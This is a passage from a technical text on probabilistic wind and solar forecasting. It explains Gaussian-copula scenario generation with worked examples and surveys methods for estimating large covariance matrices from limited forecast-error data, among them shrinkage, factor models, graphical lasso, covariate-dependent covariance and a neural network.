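where F₁, …, F_d are the marginal distribution functions and C is a copula, a joint distribution function with uniform marginals. If the marginals are continuous, there is only one such C. Forecasters rely mostly on the converse, which is that any copula combined with any set of marginals gives a valid joint distribution with exactly those marginals. They can therefore take the marginals from one place and the copula from another.

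The Gaussian copula is the copula of a multivariate normal distribution with correlation matrix R:

C(u₁, …, u_d) = Φ_R(Φ⁻¹(u₁), …, Φ⁻¹(u_d)).

Φ is the standard normal distribution function, Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, and Φ_R is the joint distribution function of normal variables with mean zero, variance one and correlation matrix R.

The forecaster estimates R from past forecasts and outcomes:

1. For every past outcome x, compute the PIT value u = F(x), using the forecast issued for that site and hour.
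2. Convert it to a normal value, z = Φ⁻¹(u). A PIT value of 0.5 becomes 0, and a value of 0.975 becomes 1.96.
3. Compute the correlation matrix R of the z values.

Generating a scenario for tomorrow reverses these steps:

4. Draw independent standard normal values ε and multiply them by the Cholesky factor of R, so that z = Lε comes from N(0, R).
5. Convert each one to a uniform value, u = Φ(z).
6. Read the output from tomorrow's marginal forecast, x = F⁻¹(u).

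The marginal forecasts are unchanged because R has ones on its diagonal. Each z is therefore a standard normal variable, and each u = Φ(z) is uniform between 0 and 1. The chance that F⁻¹(u) is at most x is the chance that u is at most F(x), which is F(x). None of this depends on the other entries of R, so changing the correlations changes only how the sites' values vary together.

In a finite set of scenarios, the marginals match only approximately, so chance differences between samples can look like effects of dependence in a comparison of dependence structures. *Probabilistic Forecasting for Day-ahead Electricity Prices, Battery Trading Strategies* (2026) avoids this with a rank-based method that gives every dependence structure the same 2,500 values for each hour, in a different order. Some of the study's trading strategies depend on the worst 250 scenarios, so a few outliers could otherwise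 affect the comparison.

The numbers in R are correlations between z values, not between megawatts. The conversion from z to megawatts is nonlinear and differs by site, so it usually changes the ordinary correlation. Rank correlations stay the same because the conversion preserves order. For a Gaussian copula, they can be calculated from ρ. Spearman's rank correlation, for example, is (6/π) arcsin(ρ/2), or 0.58 when ρ is 0.6. *Weibull-Stationary Stochastic Differential Equations for Conditional Long-Horizon Wind Power Forecasting* (2026) uses this property in a model of wind speed over time. The model converts a normal process to one with a Weibull distribution, a common choice for wind speeds, using the same step x = F⁻¹(Φ(z)). The simulated speeds are always positive, and their rank correlations have an exact formula.

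### One draw for two sites

Suppose two solar plants have the following forecasts for noon tomorrow, and the z values of their past errors have a correlation of 0.6.

| Quantile | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant A (MW) | 12 | 22 | 40 | 55 | 64 |
| Plant B (MW) | 10 | 20 | 36 | 60 | 84 |

The random number generator returns the independent normal values −1.0 and 0.5. Plant A keeps its value, so z₁ = −1.0. For plant B,

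z₂ = 0.6 × (−1.0) + 0.8 × 0.5 = −0.2,

where 0.8 is √(1 − 0.6²). The normal distribution function turns these into u₁ = 0.159 and u₂ = 0.421.

The last step is to look up these levels in the quantile tables. For plant A, 0.159 is 39% of the way from the 10% quantile to the 25% quantile, so its output is 12 + 0.39 × 10 = 15.9 MW. For plant B, 0.421 is 68% of the way from the 25% quantile to the median, so its output is 20 + 0.68 × 16 = 30.9 MW. The total output in this scenario is 46.8 MW.

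With independent errors, plant B would have kept its own value of 0.5. That corresponds to a level of 0.691 and an output of 54.4 MW, which would have brought the total for the two plants to 70.3 MW. Because of the correlation, plant A's low draw moved plant B from well above its median to slightly below it.

The forecaster repeats the draw many times and reads the quantiles of the total from the results. Moradi and colleagues used 1,000 draws in *CoCopula*. About 50 of these fall below the 5% quantile of the total, so the estimate of that quantile may fall anywhere from the true 3.6% quantile to the true 6.4% quantile. With the 200 scenarios that Yao and colleagues used, the range is about 2% to 8%, and with 10,000 it is 4.6% to 5.4%. Extra draws take little computation, because the Cholesky factor is computed only once for each R.

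### The Danish wind farm study

In wind forecasting, this procedure goes back to Pinson and colleagues, who applied it to the Danish wind farm from the first section. Their data ran from March 2001 to April 2003 and contained about 16,900 forecast series, each with hourly values up to 43 hours ahead. They therefore used the procedure to join the 43 look-ahead times, not different sites. Each marginal forecast consisted of 19 quantiles, from 5% to 95% in steps of five percentage points.

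Pinson and colleagues converted the outcomes to z values and assumed that the 43 values together followed a multivariate normal distribution, which they called the simplest assumption. This amounts to a Gaussian copula, although they did not describe it as one. They mentioned copula theory as a way to model more complex dependence. Later papers therefore often describe the same calculation in different terms.

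Pinson and colleagues first checked whether the z values looked standard normal. Averaged over the 43 look-ahead times, the mean was 0.002 and the standard deviation 0.95, close to the ideal values of 0 and 1. The distribution was slightly left-skewed (−0.20) and had somewhat longer tails than a normal distribution. They attributed these deviations to marginal forecasts that were not perfectly calibrated at low output. They did not run a formal test of normality because successive errors are correlated, so the usual significance levels would not hold.

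Pinson and colleagues then generated 10,000 scenarios for each forecast and counted how many fell between successive quantiles. Each of the 20 intervals should contain 5% of the scenarios, and the actual shares were close to that. This is mainly a check on the programming, since the procedure preserves the marginals by construction. They note that scenarios built on unreliable marginals would pass this check and still be unreliable.

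Neither check tests the joint distribution. Forty-three variables can each be normal without being jointly normal. The study did not compare the hourly changes or 43-hour totals in the scenarios with those that occurred, or measure the improvement over independent draws. It showed that the method was practical, but evidence of its accuracy has to come from later tests.

### Joining sites and hours

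Pinson and colleagues left the extension to several sites for future work. It needs no new theory, only a longer list of variables. With two sites and two hours there are four: A at 9:00, A at 10:00, B at 9:00 and B at 10:00. If the correlation is 0.6 between the sites and 0.9 between the hours, and the two effects multiply, R is

| | A, 9:00 | A, 10:00 | B, 9:00 | B, 10:00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
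| A, 9:00 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.54 |
| A, 10:00 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.6 |
| B, 9:00 | 0.6 | 0.54 | 1 | 0.9 |
| B, 10:00 | 0.54 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1 |

The effects don't have to multiply. If weather takes an hour to travel from A to B, as with the fronts crossing Denmark, the entry for A at 9:00 and B at 10:00 may be larger than the one for both sites at 9:00. A matrix that covers only one hour cannot represent this delay.

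Moradi and colleagues used a matrix that covers only the sites, and drew scenarios for one hour at a time. This is enough to estimate the quantiles of each hour's total, which was their aim, but not the change in the total between two hours, because the scenarios don't link one hour to the next.

In *Weather-Informed Probabilistic Forecasting and Scenario Generation in Power Systems*, Zhang, Zandehshahvar and colleagues (2024) generated scenarios jointly across sites and hours in the MISO grid. They forecast 286 wind farms and 376 solar farms for the next 48 hours. Each solar scenario is one draw of 376 × 48 = 18,048 numbers, which they rearrange into a table with a row for each farm and a column for each hour.

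The steps are the same as for two plants, but the matrix is much larger. For the solar farms it contains about 163 million different pairs, and a year of hourly data provides at most 8,760 overlapping 48-hour windows to estimate them. With fewer observations than variables, the estimated matrix is singular, meaning that some combinations of errors appear to have no variance, and a standard Cholesky routine fails. The next section covers ways to work around this.

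### Where the procedure goes wrong

#### Miscalibrated marginal forecasts

Miscalibrated marginal forecasts give the z values the wrong mean or variance. If a site's forecasts are too high, its z values have a negative mean. If the forecasts are too narrow, the z values have a variance above 1.

Yao and colleagues trained one of their models mostly on months when the computing cluster was less busy than in the test period, and its forecasts were too narrow. Its 90% intervals for the next 24 hours contained only 63.4% of outcomes. If the z values are normal with mean zero, this coverage implies a standard deviation of about 1.8 and a variance of about 3.3.

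Whether this damages R depends on the formula. In their 2025 study, Moradi and colleagues estimated the matrix as ZZ′/T, where Z has a row of z values for each site and T is the number of hours. This is a correlation matrix only if every row has mean 0 and variance 1. With a variance of 3.3, the diagonal entries are 3.3 instead of 1. Draws from that matrix are too spread out, with 37% falling outside the site's 90% interval, so the scenarios no longer follow the marginal forecasts. The added spread is in the right direction, because those forecasts were too narrow, but it is unintended. In *CoCopula*, the same group computed an ordinary correlation matrix by subtracting each row's mean and dividing by its standard deviation.

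Pinson and colleagues rescaled their matrix to put ones on the diagonal, but did not subtract the means. This was harmless for their data, where the means were almost zero, but with biased forecasts the omission would create false correlation. Suppose the errors at all sites are independent, but every site's z values have mean −0.5 and variance 1. The average product of two sites' z values is then 0.25 and the average square is 1.25, so rescaling gives a correlation of 0.2. For 100 equally uncertain sites, that correlation makes the standard deviation of the total about 4.6 times too large.

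An ordinary correlation matrix avoids both problems in R, but it can't repair the marginal forecasts. The scenarios reproduce the faults in each forecast and carry them into the total. Moradi and colleagues found that site forecasts in three US grids covered too few outcomes around sunrise and sunset, and that the fleet intervals often had worse coverage at the same hours. They corrected the fleet intervals afterwards with conformal prediction, which a later section describes. A simpler precaution is to check the mean and variance of each site's z values before estimating R, and to recalibrate the forecasts for any site where they are far from 0 and 1.

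#### Quantile tables without tails

A table of quantiles does not define the distribution beyond its lowest and highest entries. *Probabilistic Forecasting of Regional Net-load with Conditional Extremes and Gridded NWP* (2021) notes that this may not matter for some uses, but it does for sampling and for copulas.

The quantile table's limited range causes problems when estimating R as well as when drawing scenarios. If the table runs from 5% to 95%, one outcome in ten lies outside it even when the forecasts are calibrated. Assigning such an outcome a PIT value of 0 or 1 makes the corresponding z minus or plus infinity, and a single infinite value makes the site's correlations impossible to compute.

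In the drawing step, one value in ten again falls outside the table. If the program substitutes the nearest quantile, a normally distributed forecast loses about 9% of its standard deviation. The loss is about 4% with a table from 2.5% to 97.5%, the range that Yao and colleagues used for the cluster. The effect on extreme totals is worse, because correlated draws put many sites in their lower tails at once, and the fleet's simulated output can't fall below the sum of the sites' lowest tabulated quantiles.

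One remedy is to set the 0% and 100% quantiles to physical limits, such as zero and full capacity, and interpolate. This works if the table's outermost levels are close to 0% and 100%. Otherwise the forecaster can attach a formula for the tails. Pinson and colleagues combined the two, using exponential tails that end at zero and capacity. *Seamless short- to mid-term probabilistic wind power forecasting* (2025) starts from the same 19 quantile levels and joins them with a smooth curve that never decreases. It then fits a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard model for extremes, to each tail separately.

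Hours when the output is certain cause a related problem. A solar plant produces nothing at midnight and the forecast is always right, so there is no error to correlate. If a program assigns every site the same PIT value for those hours, the sites appear to agree perfectly at night, which inflates the correlations in R. Moradi and colleagues left out night hours in *CoCopula*, and in their earlier study they also left out hours near sunrise and sunset when output was below 4% of capacity.

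#### Observed and unobserved hours

A 43-hour forecast can't be fully verified until 43 hours after it is issued. At noon today, the latest one with a complete set of errors was issued at 5 p.m. the day before yesterday. The forecast from 7 a.m. today has five known errors and 38 unknown ones. Pinson and colleagues therefore used the matrix from 43 hours earlier, which was based only on fully verified series.

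Accepting the delay is better than the alternatives. Filling in the unknown errors with zeros weakens the estimated correlations at long look-ahead times. Computing each correlation from whatever pairs are available uses different days for different entries, so the resulting matrix may imply a negative variance for some weighted sum of the errors. If it does, no multivariate normal distribution can have that matrix, and the Cholesky step fails.

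In tests on historical data, the more serious risk is using errors that the forecaster could not have known at the time, which makes the method look better than it is. Yao and colleagues guarded against this by estimating the copula's correlation matrix in July and testing the scenarios in August and September. They assigned a forecast to a period only if all the hours it covered fell within that period. For a method that reuses whole sequences of past errors, they used only sequences that had been fully observed when the new forecast was issued.

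When forecasters update scenarios partway through a day, they should condition the remaining hours on the output already observed. Suppose the 10:00 output at a plant corresponds to z = −1.0, and errors an hour apart have a correlation of 0.9. A new draw from N(0, R) would ignore this observation, so the value for 11:00 should instead come from a normal distribution with mean 0.9 × (−1.0) = −0.9 and standard deviation √(1 − 0.9²) = 0.44. The same calculation works for any number of observed and remaining hours, using the corresponding blocks of R.

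## Estimating the covariance matrix from limited data

In the MISO study by Zhang and colleagues, the 286 wind farms alone have 13,728 dimensions over 48 hours, with about 94 million distinct correlations to estimate. A year of hourly forecasts gives only 8,713 complete samples, and successive samples share 47 of their 48 hours. One forecast a day would give about 365 samples a year.

Zhang and colleagues computed an ordinary correlation matrix from such overlapping windows. Other methods make up for the missing data by assuming something about the matrix, for example that correlation depends only on distance. The least harmful assumption depends on how the scenarios will be used.

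### What too few samples do to the matrix

From here on, p is the number of dimensions and n the number of past samples. If the z values have mean zero, the sample covariance matrix is

S = (z₁z₁′ + … + zₙzₙ′)/n.

Each sample adds information about one direction in p-dimensional space, so S has variance in at most n linearly independent directions, which means its rank is at most n. If p is larger than n, at least p − n linearly independent weighted sums of the errors have an estimated variance of exactly zero. The wind farms have at least 5,015 such sums.

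Suppose the errors at sites A, B and C were 1, 2 and 3 MW on Monday and 2, −1 and 1 MW on Tuesday. On both days, the error at C equalled the sum of the errors at A and B. This is a coincidence, but with three sites and two days some such relationship always exists. The sample covariance matrix gives A + B − C zero variance, so the same relationship holds exactly in every scenario drawn from it.

This matters little for a total chosen in advance, because w′Sw is just the past variance of that total, and a year of independent days estimates it to within about 7%, however many sites there are. It matters more when a calculation relies on the combinations with the least variance. An optimiser searching for a low-risk portfolio of plants will select one of the 5,015 and treat it as riskless. Updating scenarios partway through a day requires inverting part of the matrix, which turns the smallest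 variances into the largest numbers. Ledoit and Wolf (2004), in *A well-conditioned estimator for large-dimensional covariance matrices*, therefore look for an invertible matrix whose inverse doesn't amplify estimation error.

Having more samples than dimensions reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If 100 independent errors each have variance 1, every weighted sum of them whose squared weights add up to 1 also has variance 1. But when the variances are estimated from 400 independent samples, they range from about 0.25 to 2.25 depending on the weights. Someone who picks the combination with the lowest estimated variance will underestimate its standard deviation by about half.

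Individual correlations can be estimated much more accurately. The standard error of a correlation is about (1 − ρ²)/√n, so 365 independent days give a standard error of 0.05 when the true value is 0 and 0.01 when it is 0.9. Overlapping samples provide less information. If each site's errors have a correlation of 0.9 from one hour to the next, the 8,713 wind samples estimate a zero correlation about as well as 915 independent ones, with a standard error of 0.033. That is accurate enough for any one pair, but if all 94 million true correlations were zero, more than 200,000 estimates would still be above 0.1 or below −0.1.

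### Shrinkage

Shrinkage averages the sample matrix with a simple matrix that can't be singular. Ledoit and Wolf use the identity matrix, scaled to the average variance:

Σ̂ = (1 − α)S + αμI.

Here I is the identity matrix, μ is the average of the variances on the diagonal of S, and α is a number between 0 and 1. The Python library scikit-learn computes the estimate in this form with its function *scikits.learn.covariance.LedoitWolf*. For a correlation matrix, μ is 1, so the formula leaves the diagonal unchanged and multiplies every correlation by 1 − α. Any weighted sum of the variables whose squared weights add up to 1 then has a variance of at least α.

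Ledoit and Wolf derived a formula that sets α from the data. It minimises the expected squared error of the matrix as n and p grow large together, and it doesn't require normal errors.

The drawback is a bias towards independence. In the earlier example of 100 sites with a correlation of 0.1, setting α to 0.2 reduces the correlation to 0.08 and the standard deviation of the total from 330 to 299 MW. A nominal 90% interval then covers 86% of outcomes. Shrinking towards a matrix in which every pair has the average correlation works better for totals. It reduces the differences between pairs but leaves the variance of an equally weighted total of the z values unchanged.

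The formula for α also assumes independent samples. When windows overlap, the covariance estimate has more error than the formula allows for, so the formula shrinks it too little. In that case, forecasters can instead choose the α that works best on data from a later period.

Ledoit and Wolf (2012), in *Nonlinear shrinkage estimation of large-dimensional covariance matrices*, separately adjust each eigenvalue, which is the variance along one of the matrix's main axes. They report that the simple average achieves most of the possible improvement when p is large relative to n or when the true eigenvalues are close together. Regional weather errors probably have a few very large eigenvalues and many small ones, so the newer method may be worth trying where samples are plentiful.

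*Eigenvector overlaps in large sample covariance matrices and nonlinear shrinkage estimators* (2024) describes this family of estimators as among the most common choices when nothing is known about the structure of the matrix. Energy forecasters know something about that structure because they know where the sites are and how many hours apart two forecasts are.

### Covariance functions of distance or time

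A covariance function replaces the table of correlations with a curve. The powered exponential is

C(r) = σ² exp(−(θr)^γ), with 0 < γ ≤ 2,

where r is the distance between two sites or the gap between two look-ahead times, θ sets how fast the covariance falls, and γ sets the shape of the fall. With σ = 1, γ = 1 and θ = 1/300 per kilometre, the correlation is 0.72 at 100 km, 0.37 at 300 km and 0.04 at 1,000 km. The Matérn function is

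C(r) = σ² (2^(1−ν)/Γ(ν)) (θr)^ν K_ν(θr),

where Γ is the gamma function and K_ν is a modified Bessel function. The parameter ν controls how smoothly errors vary over short distances, and ν = 1/2 gives the same exponential curve as γ = 1.

Two or three parameters now replace thousands or millions of correlations, and the resulting matrix is always valid for straight-line distances. The forecaster can also include a wind farm that opened last month, because its correlations follow from its location. A function of distance multiplied by a function of time can cover sites and hours together.

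In *Covariance structures for high-dimensional energy forecasting*, Browell, Gilbert and Fasiolo (2022) fit such curves to the empirical correlations by weighted least squares. They give the most weight to correlations close to 1, since those estimates are the most precise.

The method assumes that covariance depends only on separation, so it must be the same everywhere (stationary) and in every direction (isotropic). Neither holds for the data in the first section. Danish wind errors were more strongly correlated from north to south, and pairs of Texas wind farms the same distance apart had widely different correlations. The two functions above are also always positive and decrease with separation, so they can't reproduce the negative correlations between distant solar regions or the rise in correlation between errors 24 hours apart. Browell and colleagues list a periodic function that could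 help with the daily pattern.

### Factor models

A factor model assumes that a few shared patterns cause all the correlation:

z = Bf + u, which gives Σ = BB′ + D.

The k factors in f are independent standard normal variables. B contains each dimension's sensitivity to each factor, and D is a diagonal matrix with the variances of the local errors u. The shared polling error in the election models is a one-factor example.

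With ten factors, the wind farm matrix requires about 150,000 numbers instead of 94 million. It is nonsingular as long as every local variance is positive. Sampling also takes little computation, because each scenario requires only ten shared random values and one local value per dimension, with no Cholesky factor of the full matrix. Zhang and colleagues mention DeepVAR, a neural network forecaster that uses this kind of low-rank structure in its Gaussian copula to save computation.

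A factor model can accurately estimate the variability of total output but misestimate the variability of the difference between neighbouring sites. Suppose the 100 sites form 50 pairs of close neighbours with a correlation of 0.5, and all other correlations are 0.1. A single-factor model that gives every pair a correlation of 0.1 estimates the standard deviation of the total at 330 MW, close to the true 336 MW. It estimates the standard deviation of the difference between two neighbours at 13.4 MW, but the true value is 10 MW. A grid operator concerned about one power line between two neighbouring plants would need more factors or a different model.

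### Sparse precision matrices

The precision matrix Q is the inverse of the covariance matrix. *Learning from Forecast Errors* (2020) explains what a zero in it means: if the errors are jointly normal and Qᵢⱼ = 0, errors i and j are independent once all the other errors are known. Suppose three wind farms lie in a row from west to east, neighbours have a correlation of 0.6, and the outer two have a correlation of 0.36. The covariance matrix has no zeros, but the precision matrix is

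| | West | Middle | East |
|---|---|---|---|
| West | 1.56 | −0.94 | 0 |
| Middle | −0.94 | 2.13 | −0.94 |
| East | 0 | −0.94 | 1.56 |

Once the middle farm's error is known, the western farm's error doesn't help predict the eastern farm's. In a large network where weather errors pass from neighbour to neighbour, nearly all entries of the inverse covariance matrix may be zero.

The graphical lasso finds the zeros from data. It chooses the Q that minimises

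−log|Q| + tr(QS) + c Σ|Qⱼₖ|,

where |Q| is the determinant of Q and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The first two terms measure how poorly Q fits the past errors. The last is a penalty with weight c, which pushes small entries to exactly zero. *Fast same-step forecast in SUTSE model and its theoretical properties* (2022) recommends the method when n is not large compared with p, and reports that it improved forecasts of bus congestion.

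Carmona and Yang (2021), in *GLASSO Model for Electric Load and Wind Power*, applied an extension of the graphical lasso to forecast errors for the Texas grid. They dealt with heavy tails in some of the errors before fitting the normal model. They estimated one network of links for time and another for place, and the links between places matched the zones' positions on the map. This match is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the scenarios have the right spread. Carmona and Yang (2022), in *Joint Stochastic Model for Electric Load, Solar and Wind Power*, extended the method to individual plants.

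Modelling time and place separately saves many parameters, but the error depends on how the two are recombined. *Tensor Graphical Lasso (TeraLasso)* (2017) compares methods on wind speeds, training each on 30 summer days from one year and testing it on the same 30 days in 50 other years. TeraLasso, which adds a precision matrix for time to one for place, had a normalised error of 0.07. Two methods that multiply the matrices had errors of 0.76 and 0.90. Forecast errors may behave differently from wind speeds.

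The main weakness of sparse models is that they handle shared errors poorly. If every site responds to the same regional weather error, every pair of sites remains correlated even when the errors at all the other sites are known, so Q has no zeros. *Combining Forecasts under Structural Breaks Using Graphical LASSO* (2022) handles this by fitting common factors first and applying the graphical lasso to what remains. That work combines competing forecasts of a single quantity, but the same two steps would suit a fleet with both regional and local errors.

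#### A test on 15 Danish wind zones

In *Space-time trajectories of wind power generation*, Tastu, Pinson and Madsen (2015) compared a sparse model with simpler and fuller ones. They forecast wind power in 15 zones of western Denmark up to 43 hours ahead, which gives 645 dimensions and 207,690 correlations. They used 8,016 hourly forecast series from 2006 for estimation and 7,872 later ones for testing.

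The sample precision matrix was very sparse, linking each zone only to itself at nearby hours and to its closest neighbours to the north, east, south and west. Links to the western neighbour extended up to two hours in either direction, while links to the northern neighbour covered only the same hour. Tastu and colleagues attribute this to the prevailing westerly wind, which brings weather to the western zone first. Their model lets links differ by direction and precision rise with look-ahead time, using ten parameters shared by all zones.

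They scored the models with the log score, the negative logarithm of the probability density that the joint forecast gave to the outcome, so lower is better. The unit is the nat, and an improvement of one nat means the density was about 2.7 times higher.

| Dependence model | Parameters | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 853 |
| Successive hours only | 1 | 410 |
| Space and time effects that multiply | 6 | 358 |
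| Sparse model with directions | 10 | 318 |
| Sample correlation matrix | 207,690 | 268 |

A model with a single parameter for the link between successive hours achieved three quarters of the sample covariance matrix's improvement over independence, and a model with ten parameters achieved 91%. The sample matrix was still the best by 50 nats.

A rule of thumb from likelihood theory helps explain this result. If samples are independent and far more numerous than dimensions, estimating each parameter worsens the expected log score by about 1/(2n) nats per forecast on new data. For the sample matrix, the total loss is 207,690/(2 × 8,016), or about 13 nats. Overlap between the series must have increased this loss, but the sparse model evidently lost even more by omitting real structure. With 800 series, the sample matrix would have been barely invertible, and the ranking would almost certainly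 have reversed.

Some parameter values in a parametric precision matrix also imply negative variances. Tastu and colleagues checked whether each candidate set of parameters gave a valid matrix and rejected those that did not. They warn that adding a zone can make previously valid parameters invalid, so the forecaster may have to refit the model whenever the set of zones changes.

### Covariance that changes over time

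So far every sample has counted equally. If the pattern of errors drifts, old samples describe a forecasting system or a season that no longer applies. Pinson and colleagues updated the matrix at the Danish wind farm every hour with

Σₜ = λΣₜ₋₁ + (1 − λ)zₜzₜ′,

and then rescaled it to restore ones on the diagonal. The forgetting factor λ was 0.995, so a sample's weight halves in about six days, and the matrix rests on roughly 200 hourly observations. They called this value quite arbitrary, though consistent with the time that large weather systems take to cross Europe, and knew of no theory for choosing a better one.

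A short memory makes the shortage of data worse. If errors have a correlation of 0.9 from hour to hour, the estimate of a correlation whose true value is zero has a standard error of about 0.15 under this scheme. Raising λ to 0.9995 extends the memory to about 12 weeks and cuts the standard error to 0.05. This casts some doubt on the change in the error pattern that Pinson and colleagues observed over three months. The forecasting system may have changed, but one or two badly forecast storms within a week could have had the same effect.

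#### Parameters that depend on conditions

Conditions such as wind speed or time of day can change the covariance faster than any moving average can follow. Browell and colleagues therefore let the parameters of a covariance function vary smoothly with other variables, an approach they call generalised additive covariance (GAC).

They tested it on simulated data, with 5,000 samples for fitting and 5,000 for testing. In one simulation, the correlation among six variables declined at a rate that depended on a known outside variable. In the other, the 51 variables represented successive look-ahead times, and errors persisted longer at later times. Relative entropy measures how far an estimate is from the true distribution and is zero for a perfect estimate.

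| Estimate | Log score | Relative entropy | Energy score | Variogram score, order 0.5 | Variogram score, order 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Six variables** | | | | | |
| Sample matrix | 6.993 | 0.292 | 1.607 | 3.777 | 11.950 |
| GAC, straight line | 6.930 | 0.147 | 1.606 | 3.736 | 11.810 |
| GAC, smooth curve | 6.921 | 0.108 | 1.605 | 3.724 | 11.770 |
| True covariance | 6.870 | 0 | 1.605 | 3.697 | 11.670 |
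| **51 variables** | | | | | |
| Stationary function | 28.98 | 3.073 | 4.811 | 314.7 | 995.1 |
| Sample matrix | 27.97 | 0.269 | 4.813 | 312.8 | 989.4 |
| GAC | 27.90 | 0.140 | 4.811 | 312.9 | 989.6 |
| True covariance | 27.83 | 0 | 4.811 | 312.8 | 989.1 |

In the six-variable case, a single fixed matrix can't follow the changes, and GAC removes more than half of the fixed matrix's excess log score. In the 51-variable case, with 5,000 samples, assuming the wrong structure did much more harm than assuming none. The stationary function has very few parameters but the wrong shape, and its log score is 1.15 nats worse than the truth. The sample matrix, which assumes no structure, is only 0.14 nats worse, close to the 0.13 that the rule of thumb gives for this many variables and samples.

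Both simulations favour GAC because the true covariance had the form GAC was designed to fit. To test the models on real data, Browell and colleagues used half-hourly forecasts of Scotland's total wind output (about 10 GW of capacity) up to 48 hours ahead. They fitted the models on 18 months of data from 2018 and 2019 and tested them on the following six months.

| Correlation matrix | Energy score | Log score | Variogram score, order 0.5 | Variogram score, order 1 |
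|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample matrix | 7.139 | Infinite | 1409 | 5444 |
| Constant parameters | 7.142 | 19.86 | 1409 | 5439 |
| GAC | 7.137 | 15.46 | 1406 | 5433 |

The sample matrix was invertible, but so nearly singular that its log score exceeded the computer's precision. GAC improved the log score by 4.4 nats over constant parameters, the only statistically significant difference in the comparison. Six months of data was not enough to distinguish the three methods on the other scores.

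The Scottish test is also narrower than the general method. The decay rate varied with look-ahead time, so the covariances changed along the forecast horizon, but the matrix was the same every day. Only the simulation tested a covariance that responds to changing conditions. When the decay rate varies along the horizon, the function may also produce an invalid matrix. Browell and colleagues replaced any invalid matrix with the nearest valid one, but they didn't find this entirely satisfactory because it makes the fitted parameters harder to interpret.

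Gioia, Fasiolo and colleagues (2022), in *Additive Covariance Matrix Models*, avoid invalid matrices by using a modified Cholesky decomposition. They forecast net electricity demand (consumption minus local generation) in the 14 regions of Great Britain's grid. They order the regions from north to south and regress each region's error on the errors of the regions before it. The regression coefficients and the leftover variances determine the whole covariance matrix, which is valid for any coefficients as long as the leftover variances are positive.

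The 14 regions need 105 such parameters, and each could depend on the weather, the hour or the date. An automated search on data from 2014 to 2017 selected 80 such effects. In the fitted model, errors in London and the West Midlands are more strongly correlated during the morning and evening ramps than at midday, and correlations between regions rise around the end of the year. When Gioia and colleagues increased the wind and rain forecasts for a 2018 storm by 25%, Scotland's errors became more variable and more strongly correlated with those elsewhere.

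The results depend on the order of the regions. Gioia and colleagues couldn't compare orderings because selecting and fitting the model took too long; the search alone took about 42 hours. Gioia, Fasiolo and colleagues later developed faster fitting methods in *Scalable Fitting Methods for Multivariate Gaussian Additive Models with Covariate-dependent Covariance Matrices* (2025), but the number of parameters still grows with the square of the number of regions.

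### A neural network that outputs the covariance

Yi and Seo (2026), in *Learning joint predictive distributions from observations with coordinate-aware covariance bounds*, use a neural network to produce a new covariance matrix for every forecast. Their network, CLARA, takes current observations from Korean weather stations and forecasts temperature, wind speed, humidity, station pressure and sea-level pressure at each station from 1 to 48 hours ahead. For each station and look-ahead time, it outputs five means and a Cholesky factor with 15 entries, which together define a normal distribution.

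The correlations are between variables at a single station. CLARA uses observations from other stations as inputs, but it doesn't produce a joint forecast for several stations or several hours. The study therefore shows what a covariance matrix that adapts to the situation can add, but its results don't directly apply to the total output of a fleet.

Yi and Seo measured the value of the network's correlations by replacing them while keeping every marginal forecast the same. They used 96 stations and six test seasons between 2023 and 2025. Assuming independence made the joint log score worse by 2.3 to 4.6 nats per station, depending on the look-ahead time. A fixed correlation matrix, estimated from past errors separately for each look-ahead time, was worse than the network's correlations by 0.38 to 1.46 nats. Both replacements did worse in every season and at every look-ahead time.

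They also swapped correlation matrices between stations, keeping the time the same. This made forecasts of the difference between the two pressures 7% to 15% worse, so the network had learned something specific to each station. For five pollutants on a Korean air-quality monitoring network, the gains were smaller, at 0.66 to 1.30 nats over independence and 0.16 to 0.28 nats over a fixed matrix.

The effect on derived quantities varied greatly. The table shows the spread of the pressure difference relative to its spread with the network's correlations. It also shows the change in the Brier score, the mean squared error of a probability forecast, for the rare event when a station is both unusually hot and unusually dry. A negative change means the replacement did better.

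| Hours ahead | Pressure-difference spread, independent | Pressure-difference spread, fixed matrix | Hot-dry Brier score, independent | Hot-dry Brier score, fixed matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.3 times | 1.47 times | +0.7% | +0.1% |
| 3 | 9.9 times | 1.30 times | −0.1% | 0.0% |
| 6 | 12.3 times | 1.36 times | −3.1% | −1.4% |
| 12 | 16.7 times | 1.50 times | −4.2% | −2.1% |
| 24 | 25.7 times | 1.51 times | −2.9% | −2.6% |
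| 48 | 31.9 times | 1.62 times | −2.8% | −2.9% |

The pressure difference is an extreme case. Meteorologists calculate sea-level pressure from station pressure, so the two errors are almost identical and nearly cancel when subtracted. If the two pressures are equally uncertain, a 9.3-fold difference in spread implies a correlation of about 0.99, and this pair alone would contribute 1.9 nats to the advantage over independence. The 31.9-fold difference corresponds to 3.1 nats. Most of the advantage therefore probably comes from these two variables, and sites in a fleet are rarely so strongly correlated.

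The learned correlations slightly improved forecasts of the hot-dry event, which occurs only about 0.5% of the time, at one hour but made them worse from six hours on. One possible reason is that a correlation fitted mostly to ordinary days describes rare extremes poorly, a problem the next section covers.

#### When a safeguard hides the correlation

Yi and Seo also found that a common safeguard against singular matrices can distort the result. Each diagonal entry of a Cholesky factor is the standard deviation of one variable once the preceding variables are known. Programmers often set a minimum for these entries so that the matrix stays invertible; here it was 0.05 in standardised units. Like shrinkage, this minimum stops any combination of variables from looking certain, even the difference between the two pressures, which really is almost certain.

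When the network predicted both pressures directly, the minimum kept the uncertainty in sea-level pressure, given the other variables, at 0.41 hPa or more. One hour ahead, the predicted variance of the difference between the two pressures was 10.5 times its actual mean squared error. A fixed correlation matrix then did better than the learned one.

Yi and Seo fixed this by having the network predict station pressure and the pressure difference, each relative to its usual value at that station. The minimum of 0.05 now corresponded to about 0.05 hPa for the difference. The predicted variance of the difference fell to between 1.0 and 1.3 times its mean squared error, and the learned correlations then outperformed the fixed ones. Keeping the original variables and lowering the minimum to 0.005 also improved the joint log score but made the forecasts of temperature, humidity and wind speed 1.1%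 to 2.3% worse.

The same precaution makes sense for energy forecasts. If the quantity of interest is a small difference between two large, closely related quantities, modeling the difference directly is safer than relying on shrinkage to preserve it.

### Choosing a method

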